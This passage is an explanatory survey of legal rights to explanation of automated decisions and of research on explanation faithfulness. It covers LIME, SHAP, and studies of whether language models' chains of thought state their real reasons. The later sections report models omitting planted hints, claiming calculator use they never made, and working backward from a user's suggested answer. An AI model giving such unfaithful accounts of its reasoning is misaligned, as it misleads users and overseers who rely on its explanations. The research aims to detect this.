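The differences between these forms matter in law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. In 2023, Gyevnar and colleagues reported that lawyers disagreed about whether this created a right to an explanation, and that no case law had settled the matter. It was also unclear whether the law required a general account before the decision or an account of the decision after it.

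The case that answered these questions began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet Austria told CK a score and said that it had given "equal weighting" to certain social and demographic data about her, but argued that trade secrecy protected it from having to say more. The information it gave her suggested that her credit was very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

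A court in Vienna had to decide what the company must disclose, so it asked an expert. The expert said the company should disclose at least CK's data, the mathematical formula, and the value it had assigned to her for each factor. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check that the information was accurate. The Vienna court then asked the EU's highest court what the GDPR requires.

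In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), the Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the GDPR gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the decision-making mechanism works and of the result in their own case. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data.

The Court of Justice found that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It added that a company must explain its system even if the system is complicated. The right is meant to let people express their views and contest the decision, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for it.

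The ruling is close to the definition of an explanation as a description of a reasoning process in terms its recipient can understand. The words "actually applied" rule out a justification that merely makes the decision sound sensible, and the demand for concise, intelligible information rules out a printout. The lender's letter describes every step, but there are only four, all short and easy for most people to follow, so the Court's objection to detailed descriptions probably wouldn't apply. A formula with three inputs is also far from complex, though the lender would be unwise to send it without the applicant's figures.

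The Court was more willing to accept counterfactuals. It said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is practical for a complicated model, but it is hard to reconcile with the duty to explain the procedure actually applied, since the same counterfactual can be true of two different procedures.

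A smaller uncertainty is how much detail the explanation needs. In the English text of the judgment, the description must let people understand which of their data the company used. The Court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". If identifying the data were enough, a company might try to provide only a list of inputs. The reference to procedure and principles suggests that it would have to do more.

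A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on both sides. National law can't impose a general rule that denies access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. This matters for simple programs like the lender's, where an accurate description of the steps reveals the formula.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

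For systems it classes as high-risk, the AI Act treats transparency and explanation as separate duties owed to different people. Article 13 requires the provider, which develops a system, to make it transparent enough for the deployer, which uses it, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions that include information such as the system's level of accuracy. If the lender buys its scoring program from a software company, Article 13 protects the lender but doesn't entitle the applicant to anything.

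Article 13 therefore combines interpretability with disclosure. A provider could meet much of it with documents, if the lender's staff could use them to understand a score.

*Article 86* gives a person affected by a decision the right to clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The deployer must give these explanations when it bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

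This differs from describing the system's reasoning process. Suppose a loan officer reads the score of 16, looks through the file and refuses the loan. The lender has to explain what part the score played and the main reasons for the decision, which may include the officer's own. A full account of the program's arithmetic would leave out the officer's reasons. But "our officer relied mainly on a low score, which was due to your debts and a late payment" might be enough for Article 86, although it omits nearly all the program's steps. The GDPR right in CK's case applies to decisions based solely on automated processing, so the officer's involvement could mean that it doesn't cover this refusal.

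In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many of the Act's high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the National Law Review, Article 13 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit assessment. For AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, the date is 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market have a grace period until their design changes significantly.

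The start date of Article 86 is less clear. Article 113 sets the dates, and its amended text, which Holistic AI reproduces in *Article 113*, doesn't list Article 86 among the postponed provisions. Read literally, this means Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a credit-scoring program as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A lender could argue that Article 86 doesn't cover credit-scoring programs until then.

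If a program rejects an applicant without human involvement, the applicant can rely on the GDPR in the meantime. The European Commission has also proposed changes to the GDPR, but they were still under negotiation when the law firm White & Case published *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

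## Whether the description is true of the process

Faithfulness, also called fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation matches the process that produced the output. EU law obliges a company to explain the procedure it actually applied, but an applicant who sees only the refusal and the letter explaining it can't tell whether the letter does that, however clear and polite it is. Somebody with access to the program has to check the letter against it.

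### Text built from the system's own knowledge

The designers of expert systems tried to prevent false explanations rather than test for them. To do this, Moore and Paris required that software build its explanations from the knowledge the system reasons with. For example, if the lender's software reads the deduction for a late payment from the formula, the letter stays correct when the lender changes the number.

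An explanation drawn from a program's own knowledge base may not describe how the program reached its conclusion. Moore and Paris describe a program that advised people on improving their code and might recommend replacing the command SETQ with SETF. To persuade the user, the explanation software searched the knowledge base for a difference between the two commands that mattered for keeping code easy to maintain. The knowledge base did contain that fact, but that alone doesn't show that the program used it to reach the recommendation.

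A neural network contains weights, not readable rules that software could translate into an explanation. Developers usually produce the explanation by a separate method, and then have to find out how well it matches the process the network used.

### When the outputs agree

One such method is to build a stand-in, a simpler model that imitates the original's results. Its output fidelity is the share of cases in which the two give the same result:

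output fidelity = cases with the same result ÷ all cases compared

The stand-in "refuse anyone with a late payment and approve everyone else" gives the correct result for the refused applicant, but it leaves out the debts, which took away 24 points, compared with 10 for the late payment. It also gives the wrong result for someone who earns 80,000, has a debt ratio of 10 percent and has paid late once. That person scores 30 + 40 − 8 − 10 = 52, and the program approves the loan.

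Output fidelity depends on which cases the developer compares. If the stand-in and the program disagree about 100 of 1,000 applicants, fidelity is 90 percent overall, but it could be close to zero among well-paid applicants with a late payment. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that a stand-in with 90 percent agreement is wrong a tenth of the time. A user who can't tell when it is wrong has little reason to trust any of its explanations.

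### When the outputs agree but the steps differ

Suppose everyone the lender refused last year happened to rent, and everyone it approved owned a home. The description "refuse renters" would have an output fidelity of 100 percent for that year, even though the program receives no information about housing.

Rudin describes a real dispute of this kind over COMPAS, a commercial tool used in US bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear stand-in for it that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a stand-in could use race to imitate a program that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin argues only that the stand-in can't settle whether COMPAS uses race, not that COMPAS ignores it. Rudin would call such models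 "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

A well-paid tenant's application would reveal the mistake about housing, but a stand-in can also misdescribe the process in a way that no application would reveal. Suppose one gives each applicant an allowance of 5 points plus half their income in thousands, and a burden of 0.8 times their debt ratio plus 10 points per late payment. It refuses the loan if the burden exceeds the allowance. The refused applicant has an allowance of 25 and a burden of 34. This rule is the lender's own inequality rearranged, so the two models make the same decision for every possible applicant. But the lender's program never calculates an allowance, so a letter that cited one would report steps that didn't happen.

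That error wouldn't harm the applicant, because they would still draw the right conclusions from the letter about what to change. But the developer can't detect it by comparing outputs, however many cases they try, so someone has to read the code or the trace.

### LIME: a stand-in for the neighbourhood of one case

A stand-in for a whole neural network is likely to be either inaccurate or too complicated to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which uses a stand-in that only needs to be accurate near a single case. Suppose a classifier has labeled a message from an online newsgroup as being about atheism rather than Christianity.

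1. The software represents the message as a list of words, each either present or absent.
2. It makes several thousand copies with random words deleted and runs the classifier on each.
3. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the closer the copy is to the original message.
4. It fits a linear formula to the classifier's outputs on the weighted copies, using at most a fixed number of words.
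5. It shows the user those words and their weights in the formula.

The software looks for the stand-in g that minimizes L(f, g, π) + Ω(g). L measures how poorly g imitates the classifier f, with π giving more weight to nearby copies, and Ω penalizes complexity.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried this on a classifier that correctly classified 94 percent of the test messages. The explanation for one message revealed a flaw that was not apparent from the classifier's accuracy. The influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class.

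The LIME weight for "Posting" is a claim about behaviour, namely that removing the word from messages close to this one would make the classifier lean less towards atheism. It doesn't imply that the classifier contains a step that looks for "Posting", or that the word matters as much in other messages. Even the claim about behaviour can be wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues note that highlighting patches of a photograph can't explain a model that calls sepia pictures "retro", and that there may be no linear formula that fits a model whose behaviour changes sharply near the case. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that the explanation is also uncertain because the software samples its copies at random.

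The explanation also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. Suppose a version of LIME for tables makes copies of the refused application that keep the late payment but vary income by up to 5,000 and the debt ratio by up to 5 percentage points. The best score in that range is 16 + 2.5 + 4 = 22.5, so the program refuses every copy. If LIME is given only these refusals, it will give income and debts weights of zero, although both went into the score.

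### SHAP: dividing up a difference

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, a method that divides the difference between a model's actual output and its average output among the features. SHAP uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's earnings among its members. It reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the expected output, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

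For a linear model with independent features, the order makes no difference, and the calculation reduces to

SHAP value = weight × (applicant's value − average value)

For the refused applicant, this gives the same figures as the earlier comparison with an average applicant: −5 for income, −4 for debts and −10 for the late payment. Added to the average applicant's 35, they give 16.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing a model's output among its input features has three properties. The values assigned to the features must add up to the output, absent features must receive zero, and the value assigned to a feature must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination with other features. The proof establishes a fair way to divide the output, but it doesn't show that the values describe the steps the model took to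 produce it.

Programs that calculate scores differently can produce the same SHAP values. Another lender's program deducts 8 points for a late payment and 20 points if high debts and a low income occur together, but nothing for either alone. An applicant with all three problems loses 28 points. Compared with someone who has none of them, the late payment gets a SHAP value of −8. High debts get 0 in the orders where they come before low income and −20 in the others, for an average of −10. Low income also averages −10. A third program that deducts 8, 10 and 10 points for the three problems separately would produce the same values. But if the applicant paid off the debts, they would regain 10 points under the third program and 20 under the program with the combined penalty.

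### Testing an explanation

A convincing explanation may still be unfaithful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) applies this distinction, from Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), to software that describes a network's internal states in English. A description such as "the model is deciding to soften bad news" is highly plausible but could be false. The paper argues that a check must be able to refute the explanation. Adebayo and colleagues provided one such check in 2018, which replaces a network's weights with random numbers. If the explanations stay the same, they can't be about what the network learned.

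Other tests remove features. To test comprehensiveness, experimenters delete the features the explanation names and measure how far the model's support for its output falls. To test sufficiency, they keep only those features and measure how much support remains. The two tests can give conflicting results. Suppose the lender with the combined penalty can give only one reason to the applicant who lost 28 points.

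| Reason named | Penalty that disappears if the lender removes this problem | Penalty that remains if this is the only problem | 
|---|---|---|
| Debts | 20 points | 0 points |
| Late payment | 8 points | 8 points |

The debts are the more faithful reason for the refusal by the comprehensiveness test, and the late payment is the more faithful one by the sufficiency test. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) considers these two tests and a third, which checks whether the numbers in an explanation predict changes in the output. It proves that each can rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. The paper analyses eight tests in all and concludes that they measure different things, rather than one quantity with different amounts of error. The tester has to decide whether "debts" means that the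 refusal depended on the debts or that the debts were enough to cause it.

US lenders face this choice whenever they refuse credit, because they must send the applicant their "principal reasons". According to Shanklin and colleagues, the official interpretation of the rules requires these reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender scored, but doesn't prescribe how to select them. It suggests naming the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average, either of all applicants or of those at or just above the pass mark. For the applicant who scored 16, the late payment ranks first in the comparison with all applicants, with a loss of 10 points. Suppose people at the pass mark earn 42,000 on average, have a debt ratio of 20 percent and have paid late once. Compared with them, the applicant loses 8 points for debts, 1 for income and none for the late payment. Both notices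 would be accurate, but the applicant would try to fix a different problem depending on which one the lender sent.

Some tests are too easy, such as one described in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), which checks whether the values assigned to the features add up to the change in output. Any method designed to make them add up, such as SHAP, passes automatically, so passing is no evidence in its favour.

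A harder test is to change something inside the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) examined 116 learned features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers try to match with concepts. The experimenters altered the features and compared the effects with the importance SHAP had assigned. In the part of the study that used a linear model, the correlation was 0.256 for the size of the effects, weak but unlikely to be chance, and −0.054 for their direction, indistinguishable from zero. The linear model's own weights correlated better with direction, at 0.410. SHAP therefore gave some indication of which features mattered but almost none of the direction of their effects. Agreement on size was lower when the experimenters altered the features throughout the text instead of only at its last word or word fragment.

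Interventions on a model can give misleading results. A network that was never trained on sentences with half their words missing may react to the gaps rather than to the loss of a particular word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an explanation as faithful only if it predicts the effects of interventions to within a stated tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered states.

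*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) takes a more modest approach, using methods like LIME and SHAP to suggest claims, then checking them with tools that run the model. "Without the late payment, the program would have approved the loan" is easy to check by entering zero late payments, for which the program returns 26, but no single run would settle the claim that "debts were the main factor". The drawback, according to the paper, is that claims a run can settle are narrower and may be less informative.

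Passing all these tests would still only tell us about the model. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation, even together, don't show that the model works the way the world does. A faithful letter can report that late payments lowered a credit score by 10 points without showing that paying late makes anyone more likely to default.

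### Rudin's alternative

To avoid these difficulties, Rudin proposes using models that people can follow directly for high-stakes decisions, instead of explaining black boxes. The formula or list of rules is then its own explanation, so there is no second model that might differ from it.

Rudin disputes the usual objection that simple models are less accurate, calling it a myth for tables of meaningful features. On such data, different algorithms often perform about equally well after careful data preparation. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent, and being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data. For predicting arrests, a model with three rules about age and past crimes was as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors. Rudin adds that if 1 percent of those entries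 had typing errors, more than half of all COMPAS forms would contain a mistake.

Rudin also argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make that model unnecessary. This argument holds for explanations that stand in for a whole model, but not for a description of one run. The lender's letter is entirely faithful to the four steps that led to 16, yet nobody could use it alone to decide the next application. Nobody has a way to write such a letter for a large network, but this is a practical obstacle rather than a logical one.

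Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2023), in *No silver bullet*, reply that interpretable models need explaining too. For example, a decision tree might first test whether an applicant earns over 60,000 and apply different debt limits to the two groups, but refuse anyone in either group who has paid late. The path for a late payer includes income, although the late payment alone determines the result. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev look for a set of features that guarantees the output whatever the values of the other features, and from which none can be dropped. In one of their examples, two features out of five are enough. In their experiments, explanations read directly off trees and rule lists often included a lot of unnecessary information.

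This objection concerns the path's usefulness, not its truth. The tree did test income, so an account that omits that test is shorter but describes the steps less completely. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev still see a case for such models, partly because software can compute these minimal explanations efficiently.

A more serious reply is that some problems have no adequate simple model. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* makes this point and cites Watson and colleagues, who argue that doctors must use whatever technology gives the best average results, even if it is opaque. Rudin had not found a high-stakes problem that required a black box, but accepted that one might exist. Rudin's position is the stronger one for credit scores and bail, where the inputs are a table of named facts, and a lender should have to show that its network beats a simple formula. Her position is much less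 useful for systems that work on free text or photographs.

### Does a neural network have reasoning to describe?

Some people would say that a network only multiplies and adds, so an account of its "reasoning" can't be true or false. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives a careful version of this worry. Behaviour that fits logical rules is weak evidence that a system applies those rules, because networks trained to approximate rule-based systems can behave in much the same way. A network might refuse nearly every loan applicant with a debt ratio above 40 percent without any step that compares the ratio with 40 percent.

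A reasoning process, in the sense used here, is the steps from input to output. A network has billions of these steps, though many networks may not reason if reasoning means applying rules like MYCIN's. It is uncertain whether a description of the steps in terms people understand can be true, and the answer depends on the level of the description.

| Level | Example for a network that refuses a loan | What would make it true |
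|---|---|---|
| Weights | "This unit multiplied its inputs by these numbers and passed on 0.83." | The network performed exactly these operations on this application |
| Learned features | "A pattern that responds to missed payments was active and pushed towards refusal." | The pattern responds to missed payments generally, and suppressing it makes refusal less likely |
| Reasons | "The late payment counted against the applicant and outweighed a good income." | Something in the network stands for each fact, and the two affect the result in the stated directions and proportions |

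A network's computation can always be described at the level of its weights. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the full trace of a computation the "straightforward explanation" and notes that it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives this output for this input. The trace is neither concise nor illuminating. A description in terms of learned features may be wrong because a feature is mislabelled. For example, a feature labelled "missed payments" might respond to any mention of a debt collector, and the label would then mislead a reader about the next applicant.

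The level of reasons is the most contested. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) observes that people have always explained their decisions without knowing anything about their own neurons, and concludes that studying a network's internal structure will never lead to reasons. But being able to give reasons without such knowledge doesn't make them true of what happened, and the physicians who struggled to justify rules they followed are a warning against assuming that they are. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) takes the opposite approach and interprets neurons, individually and in groups, as reasons that count for or against a conclusion with different strengths. Such an interpretation could turn out to be false, so it is more useful for checking an explanation than a reason with no connection to the internals.

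### Complete or intelligible

LIME's formula penalizes complex stand-ins. A stand-in with more words can imitate the classifier more closely, but a user may not be able to take them all in. Any explanation of a large model involves the same trade-off between accuracy and length, and SHAP values make it easy to measure in the loan case. The refused applicant's score is 19 points below the average applicant's. Naming only the late payment accounts for 10 of those points, or 53 percent. Adding income brings the figure to 79 percent, and adding debts brings it to 100. If the model had 300 features, the lender might need to name dozens of them to account for as much of the gap.

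An explanation can leave factors out and still be true. "The late payment accounts for 10 of the 19 points" is true however many other factors the lender omits, and the reader can see that 9 points are unexplained. "We refuse anyone with a late payment" is about as short, but it is false. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well a LIME explanation fits the altered copies and giving users that estimate, so that they know when a short list of words is a poor guide to the model.

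## When a language model states its own reasoning

Methods like LIME and SHAP explain a model from the outside. A language model can also write a chain of thought before answering. This text could be the reasoning process itself, a record of it, a description of it, or just more output.

### How the text is generated

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the computation with the longer text. *Position* (2026), a paper about training language models to be self-consistent, treats this as two steps, which in words are:

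chain of thought ~ p(· | prompt)

answer ~ p(· | prompt, chain of thought)

The sign ~ means "drawn from the probabilities", and the bar means "given". When the model produces its answer, its input includes both the prompt and the chain. The chain can therefore affect the answer, but a fact in the prompt can also affect it without appearing in the chain.

Suppose the lender gives a language model the scoring formula and an application, and the model writes "30 + 20 = 50. 50 − 24 = 26. 26 − 10 = 16. This is below 25, so refuse." Once the text contains "26", the model can read that number back for the next subtraction. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) recommends thinking of chains of thought in this way, as a scratchpad for memory and planning and less as a narrative about reasoning. (METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models.)

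The reasoning a language model writes out is always output, and it is also part of the reasoning process if the answer depends on it. It records every token the model wrote, but not the billions of operations behind each one. It is a description of the process only if it states how the model reaches its result. For example, "I am refusing mainly because of the debts" is a claim about the process, and it may be false.

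Writing text can also help a model for reasons unrelated to the text's meaning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments by Pfau and colleagues in which meaningless filler, such as dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed, particularly after suitable training. Each extra token gives the model another round of computation, so a better answer after written reasoning doesn't by itself show that the model used what it wrote.

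### Explanations after the answer, and summaries

A user can also ask the model to explain an answer it has already given. The model then generates new text, with the question and the answer in its input. Because this text comes after the answer, it can't be part of the process that produced the answer. The model can draw on its processing of the earlier text, but it has no log of its steps, such as the history tree MYCIN kept.

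Some products show the user a summary of the chain of thought instead of the full text. The summary can mislead the user by misreporting the chain of thought, or by accurately reporting one that misdescribes the model's reasoning.

### Planted hints

To test whether a chain of thought includes the real reasons for an answer, experimenters usually plant a reason in the prompt and check whether the chain mentions it. In a 2023 experiment described by Barez and colleagues, Turpin and colleagues reordered multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter for the question they had to answer, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent. Their chains of thought gave arguments for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

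*the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay that criticizes how others have used this result, interprets it as ruling out a simple picture in which the question determines the chain of thought and the chain determines the answer. This conclusion is weaker than the claim that chains of thought are false. The two-step procedure above already allows the prompt to affect the answer directly.

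Both models are now very old. Developers have since used reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, to train reasoning models that write long chains of thought before answering. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) tested two of them, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 models with public weights. Young's experiment had four stages.

1. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint.
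2. It answered them again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same randomly chosen wrong option. In one hint, a Stanford professor believed the option was correct. In others, the model had supposedly chosen it in an earlier conversation, or someone had found it through unauthorized access to the answer key.
3. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if its answer changed to the suggested option.
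4. For each influenced answer, another language model judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint, not just whether it mentioned it.

The result is a rate:

faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose chain acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers

The judge found an acknowledgment of the hint in 69.7 percent of 10,276 influenced answers. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 percent. Size made little difference, since two models with 32 billion parameters scored 56.3 and 81.0 percent. The type of hint mattered more. The rate was 79.4 percent for the unauthorized answer key but only 35.5 percent for the model's own supposed earlier answer.

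Results for a single model, DeepSeek-R1, show that these rates depend heavily on the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) tested whether the model described the influence of a cue in the prompt. Cornish and Rogers gave the model logic puzzles. The figures for Chen's group and for Cornish and Rogers come from Young.

| Experiment | Material | How often DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint |
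|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Six kinds of hint in multiple-choice questions | 39% |
| Chua and Evans | A cue in multiple-choice questions | 59% |
| Young | Hints like those of Chen's group, but more explicit | 74.8% |
| Cornish and Rogers | 445 logic puzzles | 94.6% for harmful hints, under 2% for helpful ones |

Young suggests that clearer wording, a broader definition of acknowledgment and possible updates to the model explain the difference from the 39 percent figure. A statement like "this model's reasoning is 75 percent faithful" therefore means little without a description of the hints and the judging criteria. Comparing models within one experiment is more informative. Chua and Evans found that a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training described the cue 7 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

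Young also used a second classifier, which accepted a chain as faithful if it contained certain phrases, such as one about what a professor believes, and passed the rest to a panel of three language models. For the professor hint, this classifier rated 97.3 percent of chains faithful, compared with 53.9 percent for the first judge. The rates probably differ because many chains mentioned the professor's opinion without presenting it as a reason for the answer. A chain might note the opinion, work through the problem, and then present its agreement with the professor as a result of that work. Young compared the classifiers with each other but not with human ratings, so the first judge could also be wrong.

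A user who reads only the answer may see even less than the judge did. In a rougher keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains but only 28.6 percent of the answer texts. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 percent. Young suggests that models recognize the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. The search doesn't establish this, because a short answer leaves out most of what is in a long chain.

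Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found problems on standard test questions without them. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports it with different reasoning each time. In the lender's case, the model might say yes when asked whether the applicant is a better risk than the neighbour, citing debts. It might then say yes when asked whether the neighbour is the better risk, citing income. The model probably chose at least one of those arguments to support an answer it was going to give anyway.

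### Is leaving out a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these experiments do not distinguish unfaithful explanations from incomplete ones. A model's computation runs along many parallel paths, and turning it into a sequence of sentences always leaves out some of it, which may include the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava first repeated the hint test on three small models, and it classed at least 80 percent of the relevant chains as unfaithful. They then applied other tests to the rejected chains. One replaces the whole chain with three dots and checks whether the answer changes. Another alters the model's weights so that it unlearns one step of the chain, and checks whether this changes the answer it gives without a chain. For one of the models, at least half of the rejected chains they could examine passed the unlearning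 test, though this standard is lenient because a chain needs only one influential step to pass. A later version of the paper also covers reasoning models and reports that, in some models, more than half of the rejected chains pass other tests.

They also measured how often at least one of several chains mentions the hint. If a model produces n chains for a question and c of them mention it, the probability that at least one of k randomly selected chains does is

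faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 16 chains and the professor hint, this reached almost 0.9 for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the other two. For hints hidden in data tags or in black squares marking an option, extra chains made little difference.

Zaman and Srivastava treat the rise as a sign of incompleteness because they expect the measure to stay flat if a model is really unfaithful. However, it rises with k for any model that mentions the hint even occasionally. If one chain in ten mentions it, the chance of finding a mention among 16 chains is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. Each chain is still as likely to omit the hint as before, and the applicant receives only one explanation. The rise shows that the model can mention the hint, but not that lack of space stopped it from doing so.

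Their strongest evidence comes from separating a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain. Suppose the lender's prompt includes a note that the manager would prefer a refusal, and the model writes at length about the debts in its chain without mentioning the note. An experimenter can remove the note, keep the chain, and see whether the model still refuses. If it does, the note had at least part of its effect through the chain, by changing which facts the model wrote about. Zaman and Srivastava found that a hint can have part of its effect this way even when the chain doesn't mention it.

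A chain like that takes part in the reasoning rather than being added after the decision, but it's still a poor explanation. The applicant would learn that the debts counted, but not that the manager's note made them count so much. It's fair to call a chain incomplete if it leaves out one influence among several, but that word is too generous if the chain leaves out the reason the answer changed and presents other reasons as sufficient.

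### How a model adds 36 and 59

Omissions are easier to judge if researchers can see what the model did. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a method called circuit tracing to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024. They trained a replacement model to reproduce the work of some of the network's layers using 30 million learned features, many of which match a recognizable concept. For each prompt, they then drew a graph of the active features and how strongly each affected the others and the output. They removed the minor parts of the graph, grouped related features by hand, and tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

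For example, the model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph contained a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also a direct path from Dallas to Austin. When the experimenters replaced the Texas features with California ones, the output changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that "Texas" was a real step in the process, although the word never appeared in the output.

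They also asked the model to add 36 and 59 and reply in one word. It answered correctly. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method children learn at school.

| | The model's account | What circuit tracing found |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit | 6 + 9 = 15, so carry the 1 | A memorized association: a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a sum ending in 5 |
| Size of the sum | 3 + 5 + 1 = 9 tens | At the same time, a rough estimate that the sum is near 92 |
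| Final result | Put the digits together: 95 | Combine "near 92" with "ends in 5": 95 |

The account is partly right, since the model did use the fact that 6 and 9 make a number ending in 5. But the researchers found no carrying and no separate addition of the tens. Another test supports their description of how the model computes the last digit. The same feature was active when the model predicted the year 1995 in an academic citation, and when the researchers replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

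Lindsey and colleagues suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but develops its own method of adding during training without examples of that method to copy. The school method is a good description of how a person could add 36 and 59, but a poor description of how this model added them. *Unreliable narrators* (2026), an article from the Canadian AI institute Amii, similarly compares reasoning traces to what a tutor might say when helping someone study.

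In the addition case, the model answered in one word and explained its method only when asked afterwards. The case shows that a model can be wrong about how it reached an earlier answer, though Barez and colleagues list it as evidence against chains of thought. If the model had written out the school method first and read the carried 1 back from its own text, the method might have been part of the process. Even then, it would probably have worked out 6 + 9 from memory, so the text would describe the steps between the written numbers but not how the model produced each number.

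### One honest calculation and two invented ones

Lindsey and colleagues found chains of thought that misreported the model's reasoning. In one example, the model had to work out the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had no access to one, and the attribution graph showed no sign of a calculation. The researchers concluded that the model was probably guessing, but they couldn't rule out a calculation that their method had missed.

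In another example, a person told the model they had worked out the problem by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply a cosine by 5. The graph showed the model dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8, then presenting 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought changed to lead to the new one. In a similar problem that needed the square root of 0.64, the model actually computed the root of 64 and reached the right answer whatever the person suggested.

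In the cosine chain, the model omitted the hint and also reported calculating the answer from the cosine, when it had worked from the answer to the cosine. Calling the chain incomplete would be inaccurate, because no addition could make the stated step true. The hint experiments can't distinguish this kind of case from a harmless omission, because the chain doesn't mention the hint in either case.

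Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The replacement model also imitates the original imperfectly. Attention patterns determine how the model moves information between positions in the text, and the method takes these patterns as given, so it can't explain why the model used the person's answer. A researcher's description can be unfaithful too, but unlike the model's own account, it predicts what will happen if someone changes the model's internals, and an experiment can prove those predictions wrong.

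### What a model is able to report

A model can give accurate information about itself without being able to describe its own reasoning steps. Young cites work by Kadavath and colleagues in which language models could predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Similarly, a student may know she is good at geometry but be unable to explain how she finds a solution.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, looks for the internal states that a model can put into words. Its tool, the Jacobian lens, is named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Bownds (2026), in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, explains that the lens measures the average effect of an internal state on later output across many contexts, and so identifies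 the concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize". Gurnee and colleagues call the resulting set of states the J-space. In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) place the J-space in a band of the network's middle layers.

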